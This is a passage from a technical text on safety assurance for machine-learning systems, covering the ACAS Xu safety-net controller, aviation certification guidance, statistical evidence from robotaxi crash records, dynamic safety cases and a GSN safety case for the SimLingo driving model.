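A different approach is to accept that the network makes mistakes and store the right answer for each of them. Engineers in Pagetti's group proposed such a hybrid controller for ACAS Xu in 2021. They called the stored part a safety net. In the version that Christensen and colleagues published in August 2026, the developers build it as follows:

1. List every point on the table's grid.
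2. Train the network on all of these points.
3. Run the network at every point and compare its advisory with the table's.
4. Wherever they differ, store the point and the table's advisory in a small correction table.

In flight, the controller rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the correction table. If the point is there, the controller gives the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network to get one.

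Suppose an intruder approaches from the left and the grid has only four distances:

| Distance | Table | Network | Stored correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | Strong right | Strong right | – |
| 2,000 ft | Strong right | Weak right | Strong right |
| 3,000 ft | Weak right | Weak right | – |
| 4,000 ft | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict | – |

At 2,400 feet, the controller rounds to 2,000, finds the correction and advises a strong right turn. At 2,600 feet, it rounds to 3,000, finds no correction and uses the network's answer, a weak right turn. The hybrid controller matches the table at all four distances, while the network alone matches it at only three. With a less accurate network, the hybrid controller would still match the table but would need more corrections.

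Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for the open-source horizontal and vertical systems:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share that the networks reproduce | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Based on these shares, the correction tables hold roughly 7,500 horizontal and 810,000 vertical entries. The controllers return a result in less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and ACAS X requires one result per second.

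Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X would need without compression. This comparison overstates the savings, because the open-source grids are much smaller than the real one. The horizontal grid has about 2.15 million points. A list of the best advisory at each point, stored in one byte each, would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For the vertical system, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a tighter format would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. The study shows that the method gives correct advice on the grid, but not yet that it saves memory in a real aircraft.

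### Why the test data can be the training data

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on exactly the same points. If SMIRK's detector had been tested on its training images, it could have passed by memorising them. AMLAS keeps the verification data separate from the training data to prevent this.

The ACAS networks should memorise the right answers. This is acceptable because the controller can receive only a finite number of inputs after rounding, the right answer is known for every one, and the developers have checked them all. No untested inputs remain on which the network could fail, so the developers can calculate its error rate on the grid of rounded inputs exactly instead of estimating it.

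No other learned component discussed so far meets these conditions. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are $256^{100}$, or about $10^{241}$, possible images, and nobody has a table listing which of them show a pedestrian.

The finite grid also makes it easy to recognise the limits of the ODD, because the controller only has to compare six or seven numbers with their permitted ranges. A farm robot, by contrast, may struggle to tell sleet from snow.

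### The argument for the hybrid controller

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turned the case for the hybrid controller into a structured argument. Christensen and colleagues summarise it: the table is the specification, so agreement with the table is a complete check against the requirements, and the safety net corrects any disagreement that remains. In GSN, this reasoning could look as follows:

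- H1, goal: The hybrid controller's advice is acceptably safe throughout its ODD.
  - in context of HC1, context: The standard lookup table, which serves as the specification
  - supported by HS1, strategy: Argue that the controller gives the same advice as the table
    - in context of HA1, assumption: The table's advice is acceptably safe.
    - supported by H2, goal: Wherever there is no stored correction, the network agrees with the table.
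      - supported by HSn1, solution: Results of the complete comparison
    - supported by H3, goal: Every stored correction matches the table.
      - supported by HSn2, solution: Comparison of the corrections with the table
    - supported by H4, goal: The controller uses a stored correction whenever there is one.
      - supported by HSn3, solution: Conventional software verification
    - supported by H5, goal: The controller gives the same answers on the aircraft's computer as in the comparison.

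The step from H2–H5 to the claim that the controller matches the table is close to deductive, unlike most steps in a safety case. None of these goals contains a word like "sufficient" or "representative".

H5 is easy to overlook. Christensen and colleagues ran their comparison on a workstation, and another processor may round numbers differently. When two advisories have almost the same score, a small rounding difference can change which one the network chooses, and the correction table would have no entry for the resulting error. Developers can support H5 by repeating the whole comparison on the aircraft's hardware.

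The group's earlier 2021 argument is much larger, with 120 elements covering the development of the whole system. Its notation includes defeaters, explicit reasons to doubt a claim. One defeater is that agreement with a standard table may not be enough to validate the controller, because nobody can trace how the network reaches its answers. The group responded by comparing the hybrid controller with the table in simulated encounters.

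### Between the grid points

The guarantee covers only grid points, but aircraft are almost never exactly on one. At short range, the horizontal grid has no distances between 2,000 and 3,000 feet, and its angles are 9 degrees apart. When an intruder is 5,000 feet away, rounding its bearing to the nearest grid angle can shift it sideways by almost 400 feet.

The original system doesn't round in this way but interpolates, which means that it blends the scores of the surrounding points. This can lead to different advice. Suppose the scores in the example above are:

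| Distance | Strong right | Weak right |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | −10 | −40 |
| 3,000 ft | −12 | −10 |

At 2,600 feet, interpolation gives 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−12) = −11.2 for the strong turn and 0.4 × (−40) + 0.6 × (−10) = −22 for the weak one, so the original system advises a strong turn. The safety net rounds to 3,000 feet and advises a weak turn, so it differs from the original system here even though it agrees with the table at every grid point.

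The 2021 version covers the space between grid points, which the group divided into 304,000 boxes. They used proof tools to find every advisory that the network could give inside each box. If the network could give an advisory that the table does not give at any corner, the box went into the safety net. In the remaining boxes, the network can give only advisories found at the corners. This is weaker than requiring the network to agree with the table, because in a box with "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network may advise either one anywhere.

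The safety net of 2026 also learns only which advisory is best and discards the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to weigh several possible positions of the intruder when its sensors are imprecise (see the first section). Julian and Kochenderfer write that ACAS X also uses them to find the best action when there is more than one intruder. A controller without scores could not do either, even if it gave the best advisory at every point on the grid.

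### Fixed speeds and short ranges

The open-source systems cover only part of what the aviation standards require:

| Quantity | Open-source systems | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds in the horizontal system | 200 ft/s for both aircraft | 0 to 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s) |
| Distance in the horizontal system | Up to 56,000 ft | Up to about 85,000 ft head-on |
| Climb or descent rate in the vertical system | Up to 6,000 ft/min | Up to 10,000 ft/min |

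The fixed speeds matter most. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a horizontal grid with similar spacing over the full ranges would have about 1.2 billion points per network, over 20,000 times as many as their grid. If the networks still got 0.35% of the points wrong, each would need 4.2 million corrections. At 21 bytes per correction, 40 networks would need about 3.5 GB, more than the table they are supposed to replace. On a coarser grid like that of the actual ACAS Xu table, which has about 120 million points in total, the same error rate would require only about 9 MB of corrections. Whether the method works at full scale therefore depends on the grid and on how well the networks learn a harder function, and neither is known yet.

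In 2021, Pagetti's group also fixed both speeds, at 438 and 414 feet per second. They reasoned that this is usually the worst case, since the advice for slower aircraft is mostly similar. An argument that claims complete agreement needs to cover every case. Allowing the speeds to vary would have raised the number of boxes from 304,000 to about 37 billion.

### When the table is wrong

The hybrid controller's whole argument depends on assumption HA1, that the table's advice is safe, because the safety net reproduces the table's advice, including its mistakes.

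The table depends on its designers' model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and on the penalties they chose. In Julian and Kochenderfer's horizontal results, the original networks failed the proof when the turn rates varied even slightly. Networks trained on a table with a lower penalty for alerts passed it, but they alerted more often.

Sensor errors can also make a faithful copy go wrong. If the sensors place an intruder on the left when it is slightly to the right, the controller gives the correct advice for the sensed position rather than the actual one. With position errors of up to 5%, the horizontal networks could advise a strong left or a strong right turn in the same cell, and might keep switching between them until the aircraft met. A limit on reversals might prevent this, but it would change the specification rather than correct the network.

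Katz and colleagues report that a network sometimes does better than the table, because its output changes smoothly instead of in steps. The safety net treats any such difference as an error, so requiring exact agreement with the table can remove these improvements.

Evidence for HA1 must come from other sources. The standards bodies that adopted the table relied largely on simulated encounters. Operating experience can add only a little. In *Safety Case for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Fowler and Thomas (2012) considered it impractical to measure how much the existing system reduces collisions in real airspace. Reachability analysis could also help, because any proof about the table's advice also applies to a controller that matches the table exactly, provided the analysis uses the same rounding as the controller.

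### What the aviation authorities ask for

Pagetti describes certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations. In practice, manufacturers make this argument by following accepted standards, such as ARP4754A for systems and DO-178C for software. These standards expect engineers to refine the requirements until they cover each piece of software, then verify the software against them, which rarely works for a neural network. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have made machine learning fit the existing process for selected applications up to level C, the middle of five levels of criticality. Collision avoidance needs more assurance than level C requires, because a wrong advisory can be catastrophic.

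The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its expectations in a concept paper. Issue 02, from 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, in which the system assists people or works with them. Three of its objectives matter most for the safety net:

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | How the safety net helps |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the model performs on new inputs | No input on the grid is new, so the limit is zero |
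| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | The developers compare it with the table at every point |
| IMP-11 | The same verification for the model as installed | The comparison counts if it covers the installed version (H5) |

In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance from machine learning to artificial intelligence in general and renumbers the objectives. The consultation was still open when Christensen and colleagues wrote their paper. The draft splits LM-04 into two limits, one that the applicant derives in advance from learning theory and one that the applicant confirms by testing the finished model. The safety net satisfies the second on its grid but doesn't help with the first, and Christensen and colleagues consider the theoretical limits too loose for large networks. Applicants would therefore need EASA to accept the complete comparison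 in place of a theoretical limit.

A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is preparing ED-324/ARP6983, which will be the industry standard for machine learning in aviation. Gabreau and colleagues based their argument on a draft and warned that parts of it might have to change. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with less critical uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. All the networks in this section are of the first kind.

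The FAA has also supported work on Overarching Properties, an alternative to detailed process standards. An applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what people want (intent), that the system behaves as specified (correctness), and that any part of the system not required by the specification does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). For ACAS Xu, the complete comparison with the table is evidence of correctness, while the choice of penalties and the model of how intruders fly concern intent.

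## Operating records and simulated encounters as evidence

Once a vehicle is in service, its developers can add its operating record to the safety case. How strongly a collision-free record supports the case depends on the distance driven, how rare the collision in question is, and whether the vehicle and its surroundings have stayed the same.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

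$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the bound is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than this, its developers need $3 / (1.10 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 273 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars that each covered 100,000 miles a year would take 27 years. Other claims need even more:

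| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths observed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| No deadlier than the 2025 average | 0 | 273 million |
| No deadlier than the 2025 average | 1 | 431 million |
| At most a tenth as deadly | 0 | 2.7 billion |

The target also rises as roads get safer. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a death rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the target from 273 million to 294 million.

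*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a car deadlier than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The 95% is not the probability that the car meets the limit, which also depends on how plausible that claim was before the test.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference takes into account how plausible each failure rate was before the operating record was considered. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible rates, called a prior, and updates it with the record. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape.

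In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only part of a prior. For example, they might state only that, given the design and the tests, they are 90% confident that the car meets a strict engineering target. Many complete priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

For a record without failures, the worst prior has just two possible rates. If the car meets the target, it only just does so, at rate $\epsilon$. If it misses the target, its rate is barely above the permitted limit $p$, where it is hardest to distinguish from a good car. With prior confidence $\theta$ in the target, the confidence after $n$ clean miles is

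$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Let $p$ be the 2025 death rate, $\epsilon$ a hundredth of it, and $\theta$ 90%. Suppose that of 1,000 car models, 900 meet the target $\epsilon$ and 100 are just above the limit $p$. After 69 million miles each, about 893 of the good models and 47 of the bad ones would have no deaths on record. A model with no deaths is therefore good with probability 893/940, or 95%. The prior evidence cuts the distance needed for 95% confidence from 273 million miles to 69 million.

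The saving depends entirely on $\theta$:

| Prior confidence in the target | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

As the last row shows, an assessor whose prior confidence is high enough needs no road evidence. The prior therefore needs its own goal in the safety case. Zhao and colleagues do this in GSN in a separate framework for neural networks, with one goal for the prior knowledge from development and verification and another for the assumptions behind the statistics. Ideally, the prior would come from history, such as the share of similar systems that proved safe after similar checks. Because learned driving systems have little such history, the road-testing study suggests basing the prior on simpler fallbacks, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop.

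After a single death, the worst prior places a good car at the lowest failure rate that technology allows, because a nearly perfect car is the least likely to have had the crash. If this rate is $10^{-15}$ per mile, the value that Zhao and colleagues give as an example, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.5 billion. The classical method would need 431 million. Strong prior evidence reduces the miles that conservative inference requires while the record is clean, but after a death it can require far more than the classical method.

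Both methods assume that failures on different miles are independent, which is doubtful if a car fails repeatedly on the same stretch of road. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt independence. In its example for autonomous vehicles, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

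### Sixty-four crashes in fifty million miles

Nonfatal crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so a fleet can provide evidence about them sooner. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest public record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It covered 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

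The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes, which gave 64 for Waymo's driverless cars:

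| Crashes | Waymo | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Waymo car is hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and the interval is well below 1. The rows for pedestrians and cyclists are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a worse record. Ghost braking, or braking needlessly, tends to cause crashes in which the car is hit from behind. Waymo's rate for these crashes was also lower, but by much less, and the interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

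The 68% depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable. They were sure about 25 of the 64, and counting only those would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate of police-reported crashes. Counting all 372 driverless incidents in their sample, however minor, would put it 83% above the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair. The mix of cities matters much less. Human drivers covering Waymo's miles in each city at that city's crash rate would have had about 192 crashes, and Waymo's 64 is 67% fewer.

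The type of road is harder to adjust for. About 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may have driven more on slow streets, but no mileage figures by speed limit exist to check this. The injury comparison is also biased because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

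Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It also leaves out freeways, but it weights the human crash rates towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it allows for the estimated 32% that human drivers don't report.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
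|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |

The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals here treat the human rates as exact. With five times the mileage, the results for pedestrians and cyclists are no longer inconclusive, though they cover only crashes with injuries.

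An earlier edition of Waymo's figures covered 170.7 million miles to December 2025, and its percentages also imply three crashes with serious injury or death. The fleet apparently drove another 100 million miles without another such crash, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. Waymo's count could still rise, because the company classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until the report arrives.

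### The goals that the crash record leaves bare

In a safety case for a robotaxi, such results would support one branch of the argument:

- B1, goal: The robotaxi is acceptably safe in its operational design domain.
  - supported by B2, goal: On city streets where it has operated, the robotaxi has had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.
    - supported by BSn1, solution: Crash comparisons by IIHS and Waymo
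  - supported by B3, undeveloped goal: The robotaxi is involved in no more fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.
  - supported by B4, undeveloped goal: The next software release and the next city will be at least as safe.
  - supported by B5, undeveloped goal: The robotaxi does not obstruct emergency services.

The evidence for B2 is strong, but the IIHS study provides almost none for B3, even though it recorded no fatal Waymo crash. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which corresponds to 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million. A fleet with the same rate would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo also considers its mileage too small for a conclusion about deaths alone. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 273 million calculated above, but that calculation assumes no deaths and one unchanged system.

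B5 needs different data because Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for five minutes does not affect the crash rate, even if someone dies in the fire. The developers would have to record how often and for how long their cars delay emergency vehicles, and check the figures with the fire and ambulance services.

Neither comparison is meant to establish B1. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo addresses whether a release is "safe enough" in the safety case it prepares beforehand, and uses the crash record as a later check on that process. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer "on a limited scale".

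### Thirty billion flight hours

Aviation analysts cannot wait for enough collisions to happen, so they simulate encounters. An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft meet, fitted to radar recordings of real traffic. It produces pairs of flight paths with realistic altitudes, speeds, turns and climbs. Analysts simulate these pairs to calculate the risk ratio described in the section on top-level claims. Evaluators tested ACAS Xa, the table-based system for large aircraft, on simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, or a thousand years of flying by ten thousand aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each.

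The simulation can represent so many hours because it skips the uneventful ones. If aircraft came close once in 1,000 flight hours, for example, 30 million encounters would represent thirty billion hours. Analysts can save more time by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and correcting for this afterwards. If $f(x)$ is the real frequency of encounter $x$ and $g(x)$ its frequency in the simulation, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is

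$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{NMAC in encounter } x_i\}$$

If one real encounter in 10,000 is head-on at the same altitude, but the analysts make it one in ten in the simulation, they count each NMAC in those encounters as a thousandth of an NMAC.

This works for ACAS Xa because its logic receives only a few numbers, such as altitude and climb rate, which a simulator can generate with realistic sensor errors. The results still depend on the model's accuracy. If drones start flying in ways that the radar recordings don't contain, thirty billion simulated hours provide no evidence about that behavior.

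Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its driving system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a sample of human crashes doesn't include crashes that only a machine would cause. An aircraft encounter model also includes harmless encounters, so simulations can show when a collision-avoidance system's advice turns one into a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

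To test a car with learned perception in the same way, its developers would need to model everything that affects the camera image, including clothing, posture, light and dirt on the lens, and how often each variation occurs. The simulated images would have to cause the same errors as real ones, and the model-car experiments in the section on test results showed that this is far from certain. Simulated road users would also have to react realistically when the car brakes or hesitates.

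Developers could avoid simulating images by replacing the detector with a statistical model of its errors. The simulator would generate a pedestrian and then randomly select whether the detector registers them. This is fast enough to simulate billions of encounters, but the error model must reproduce the way misses cluster on certain people, as described in the section on hazards.

The developers would therefore need to measure how often the detector fails to detect a person for an entire encounter. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that this happens to at most one pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent real encounters without a complete miss. A fleet could record that many encounters far sooner than it could drive 273 million miles. The sample would have to represent the people the car will meet, and the developers would need a separate sample for each group they make a claim about,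 such as children or wheelchair users.

### Updates, new cities and changed traffic

The statistical inference from a past operating record to future safety assumes what Zhao and colleagues call a frozen system in an unchanging environment. For robotaxis, both the system and the environment change.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but it provides little evidence about the latest release, because updates change the system. If a fleet had driven 273 million miles without a death, but only a tenth of them on its current software, the upper bound on that software's death rate would be 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the national average.

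Developers can carry over some confidence if they can argue that the update did not make the system less safe. Suppose they are 95% confident that the old version met the limit, and 90% confident that the update did not push it over the limit. They can then be at least 85% confident in the new version. Each further update with the same doubt lowers this minimum by another ten points, so after nine updates it is 5%. To prevent this, they need new evidence for each release, such as more miles of operation or a replay of recorded encounters.

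Zhao and colleagues extend conservative inference to updated systems with a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change. The assessor can then use partial knowledge, for instance that the new version is probably no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews later work that also uses miles driven before the change when few have been driven since. These methods rely on the premise that the update was an improvement, but they cannot establish it. A retrained network can get better on average while getting worse at recognising one kind of pedestrian.

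The operating environment changes from city to city. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this estimate is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo now reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of having none. None of the cities in these comparisons gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence for a city that does.

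Traffic can change even if the software and the city stay the same. Robotaxis used to meet almost only human drivers, but they meet each other more often as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in spring 2023. Two cars running the same software may make the same wrong prediction about each other, and miles driven when robotaxis were rare include few encounters between robotaxis.

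Developers can limit the harm from all three kinds of change by first deploying each release on a small scale. If a new release first drives 100,000 miles, and its death rate is ten times the national average, the chance of a death in that trial is still only about 1%. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe operation supports a prediction about the next, limited stretch. Their *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives worst-case probabilities for such predictions of failure-free operation.

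### Tying goals to live measurements

Deaths are too rare to warn developers that something has changed. A fleet that drives a million miles a week at twice the national death rate would have a death about every 45 weeks. Developers therefore also watch more frequent events. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular goal in the safety case. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, makes such indicators part of the safety case. For some of the goals in earlier sections, they could be:

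| Goal | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The car does not brake when no collision is imminent | Emergency stops that reviewers judge needless, per 1,000 miles |
| The detector recognises pedestrians in time | Pedestrians first detected when the car can no longer stop |
| The shuttle recognises the limits of its ODD | Minutes driven outside the ODD |
| The collision guard rarely has to act | Guard activations per hour |

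The alarm threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose the second goal permits one late detection per 100,000 miles. A fleet that meets this goal and drives a million miles a week would average at most ten late detections a week. If the developers set the alarm at 19 in one week, a fleet exactly at the limit would trigger it by chance about once in 139 weeks. If the true rate rose to twice the limit, the alarm would have an 85% chance of going off within two weeks.

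An indicator is useful only if it measures the hazard. Test fleets have long counted disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on an extrapolated trend in disengagements, though they find the trend useful for planning. Disengagements can fall because the car drives better, but also because its test drivers trust it more or its route is easier.

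The measurement must also be independent of the component it checks. A car that never detects a pedestrian will not log a missed detection, so the developers need another source, such as a second sensor or a reviewer with the video. Needless braking is harder to identify because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had not braked. Analysts have to reconstruct that outcome from the recorded positions and speeds, and the result depends on their model of how the pedestrian would have moved.

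Logs also need to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" could equally describe four false alarms or four missed dangers. They found that assessors using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

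A safety case that engineers keep connected to such measurements is called a dynamic safety case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the goal it belongs to has lost its support, and so has every goal above that relies on it. A crash can have the same effect without any threshold. Federal investigators are examining one in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. In the crash statistics, this is one injury among many. In a dynamic safety case, it would reopen the goal for children near schools, and the developers would then have to:

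1. Mark the goal and those that depend on it as unsupported.
2. Restrict operation in the meantime, for instance by keeping the cars away from schools at the start and end of the day.
3. Find out whether the fault lies in the detector, the requirement, the hazard analysis or an assumption about how children behave.
4. Correct it, collect new evidence for the goal, and only then lift the restriction.

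Zhao and colleagues describe the same principle for systems that enter service with limited evidence, where operators restrict use and relax the restrictions as confidence grows. The developers could also clear an alarm by raising the threshold, so the safety case should state in advance who may change it and what evidence they need to do so. If the correction includes retraining the detector, the new version has no operating record, and its first miles near schools need the same caution as those of any new release.

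## Systems in which one model both perceives and drives

SMIRK's network only detects pedestrians, and conventional code determines when to brake. Some newer cars instead use an end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns sensor data into a driving path. *Argus* (2025), which proposes a safety framework for such cars, describes the usual design. The model receives camera images, the route and the car's speed and position. It outputs a desired speed and a few points to drive through. A conventional controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

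When one model both perceives and drives, developers lose the lower part of the emergency-brake argument in the first section. Goal G2, that the car brakes whenever a collision is imminent, still applies, but G4, that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians, does not, because there is no separate detector producing boxes that testers could compare with the true ones. Developers have to support G2 by testing the whole car.

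Stored images also can't fully test these systems. Unlike SMIRK's detector, a driving model affects what the camera sees next. When it brakes, the next image should show the pedestrian farther away than the recording does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) therefore calls replayed recordings insufficient and recommends simulations in which other traffic reacts. Much more of the evidence then depends on the simulator's realism.

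Proofs are also harder for a model that drives from images because it has no compact description of the scene, as *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) points out. The ACAS Xu networks, by contrast, have five inputs with a clear physical meaning. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that public evidence for these systems consists mostly of benchmark results.

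Engineers can still analyse hazards by starting from the car's actions. *UniSTPA* (2025) does this for an end-to-end driver-assistance system. It identifies training that favours fast cruising over safe merging from a ramp as one cause of unsafe control. The analysis yields requirements on training, monitoring and the car's behaviour, but it cannot provide a measurable limit for detector performance because the system has no separate detector.

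### SimLingo and the passenger's instructions

SimLingo is a vision-language-action (VLA) model built for research. It drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator, comments on its driving and follows instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents part of a GSN safety case for SimLingo. The paper mainly addresses a hazard that SMIRK doesn't have: a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

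The goals come from a hazard analysis of five functions: processing camera information, reaching the destination, commenting on the drive, aligning the model's actions, and rejecting dangerous instructions. The analysis also lists nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. It describes what could happen in these situations if a function failed, rates the risks, and sets safety goals for the most serious ones. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so this one adds "safe events", which describe the expected result of following a harmless instruction.

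Condensed, and with the goals renamed, the argument looks like this:

- L1, goal: SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.
  - in context of LC1, context: SimLingo drives in CARLA with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.
  - supported by LS1, strategy: Argue over SimLingo's safety goals
    - supported by L2, goal: SimLingo processes camera information properly.
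    - supported by L3, goal: SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions.
      - supported by goals for particular situations, such as an intersection
    - supported by L4, goal: SimLingo accepts safe instructions.
      - supported by goals for particular situations

L3 and L4 each come from a reusable pattern. The argument needs both because a model that refused every instruction would satisfy L3 but not L4. Yu and colleagues justify L4 by the need to reach the destination in the simulator without collecting too many penalty points. A better reason on a real road is that a passenger who shouts "stop" may have seen a child the model missed.

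The patterns divide instructions by situation because "turn left" is safe on an empty road and dangerous in front of a truck. Yu and colleagues conclude that each instruction must be explicitly labelled as safe or dangerous in its context. Developers therefore need labelled examples again, and must argue that these examples are accurate and complete.

L2 lacks the number and the supporting test report that the corresponding goal in SMIRK has. SimLingo's commentary might mention a pedestrian, but a correct comment doesn't establish that the car will brake for her. Collision avoidance is also not one of the five functions, so a pedestrian who steps out when nobody has given an instruction is covered only indirectly, by the functions of processing camera information and reaching the destination.

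Yu and colleagues complete the lowest level of the argument by searching the system's documents for evidence for each remaining goal. Their procedure has no step for a goal that lacks evidence. Such a goal should stay marked as undeveloped, and it would be safer to choose the test and the pass mark before looking for results. For L3, a test could count how many dangerous instructions the model carries out in each situation. If it carried out none of 300 randomly chosen dangerous instructions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which it obeys them would be about 1%.

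The context limits the whole claim to a simulator. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work, along with conflicts between what the model sees and its instructions. These gaps are serious because people can phrase a dangerous request in many ways.

### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

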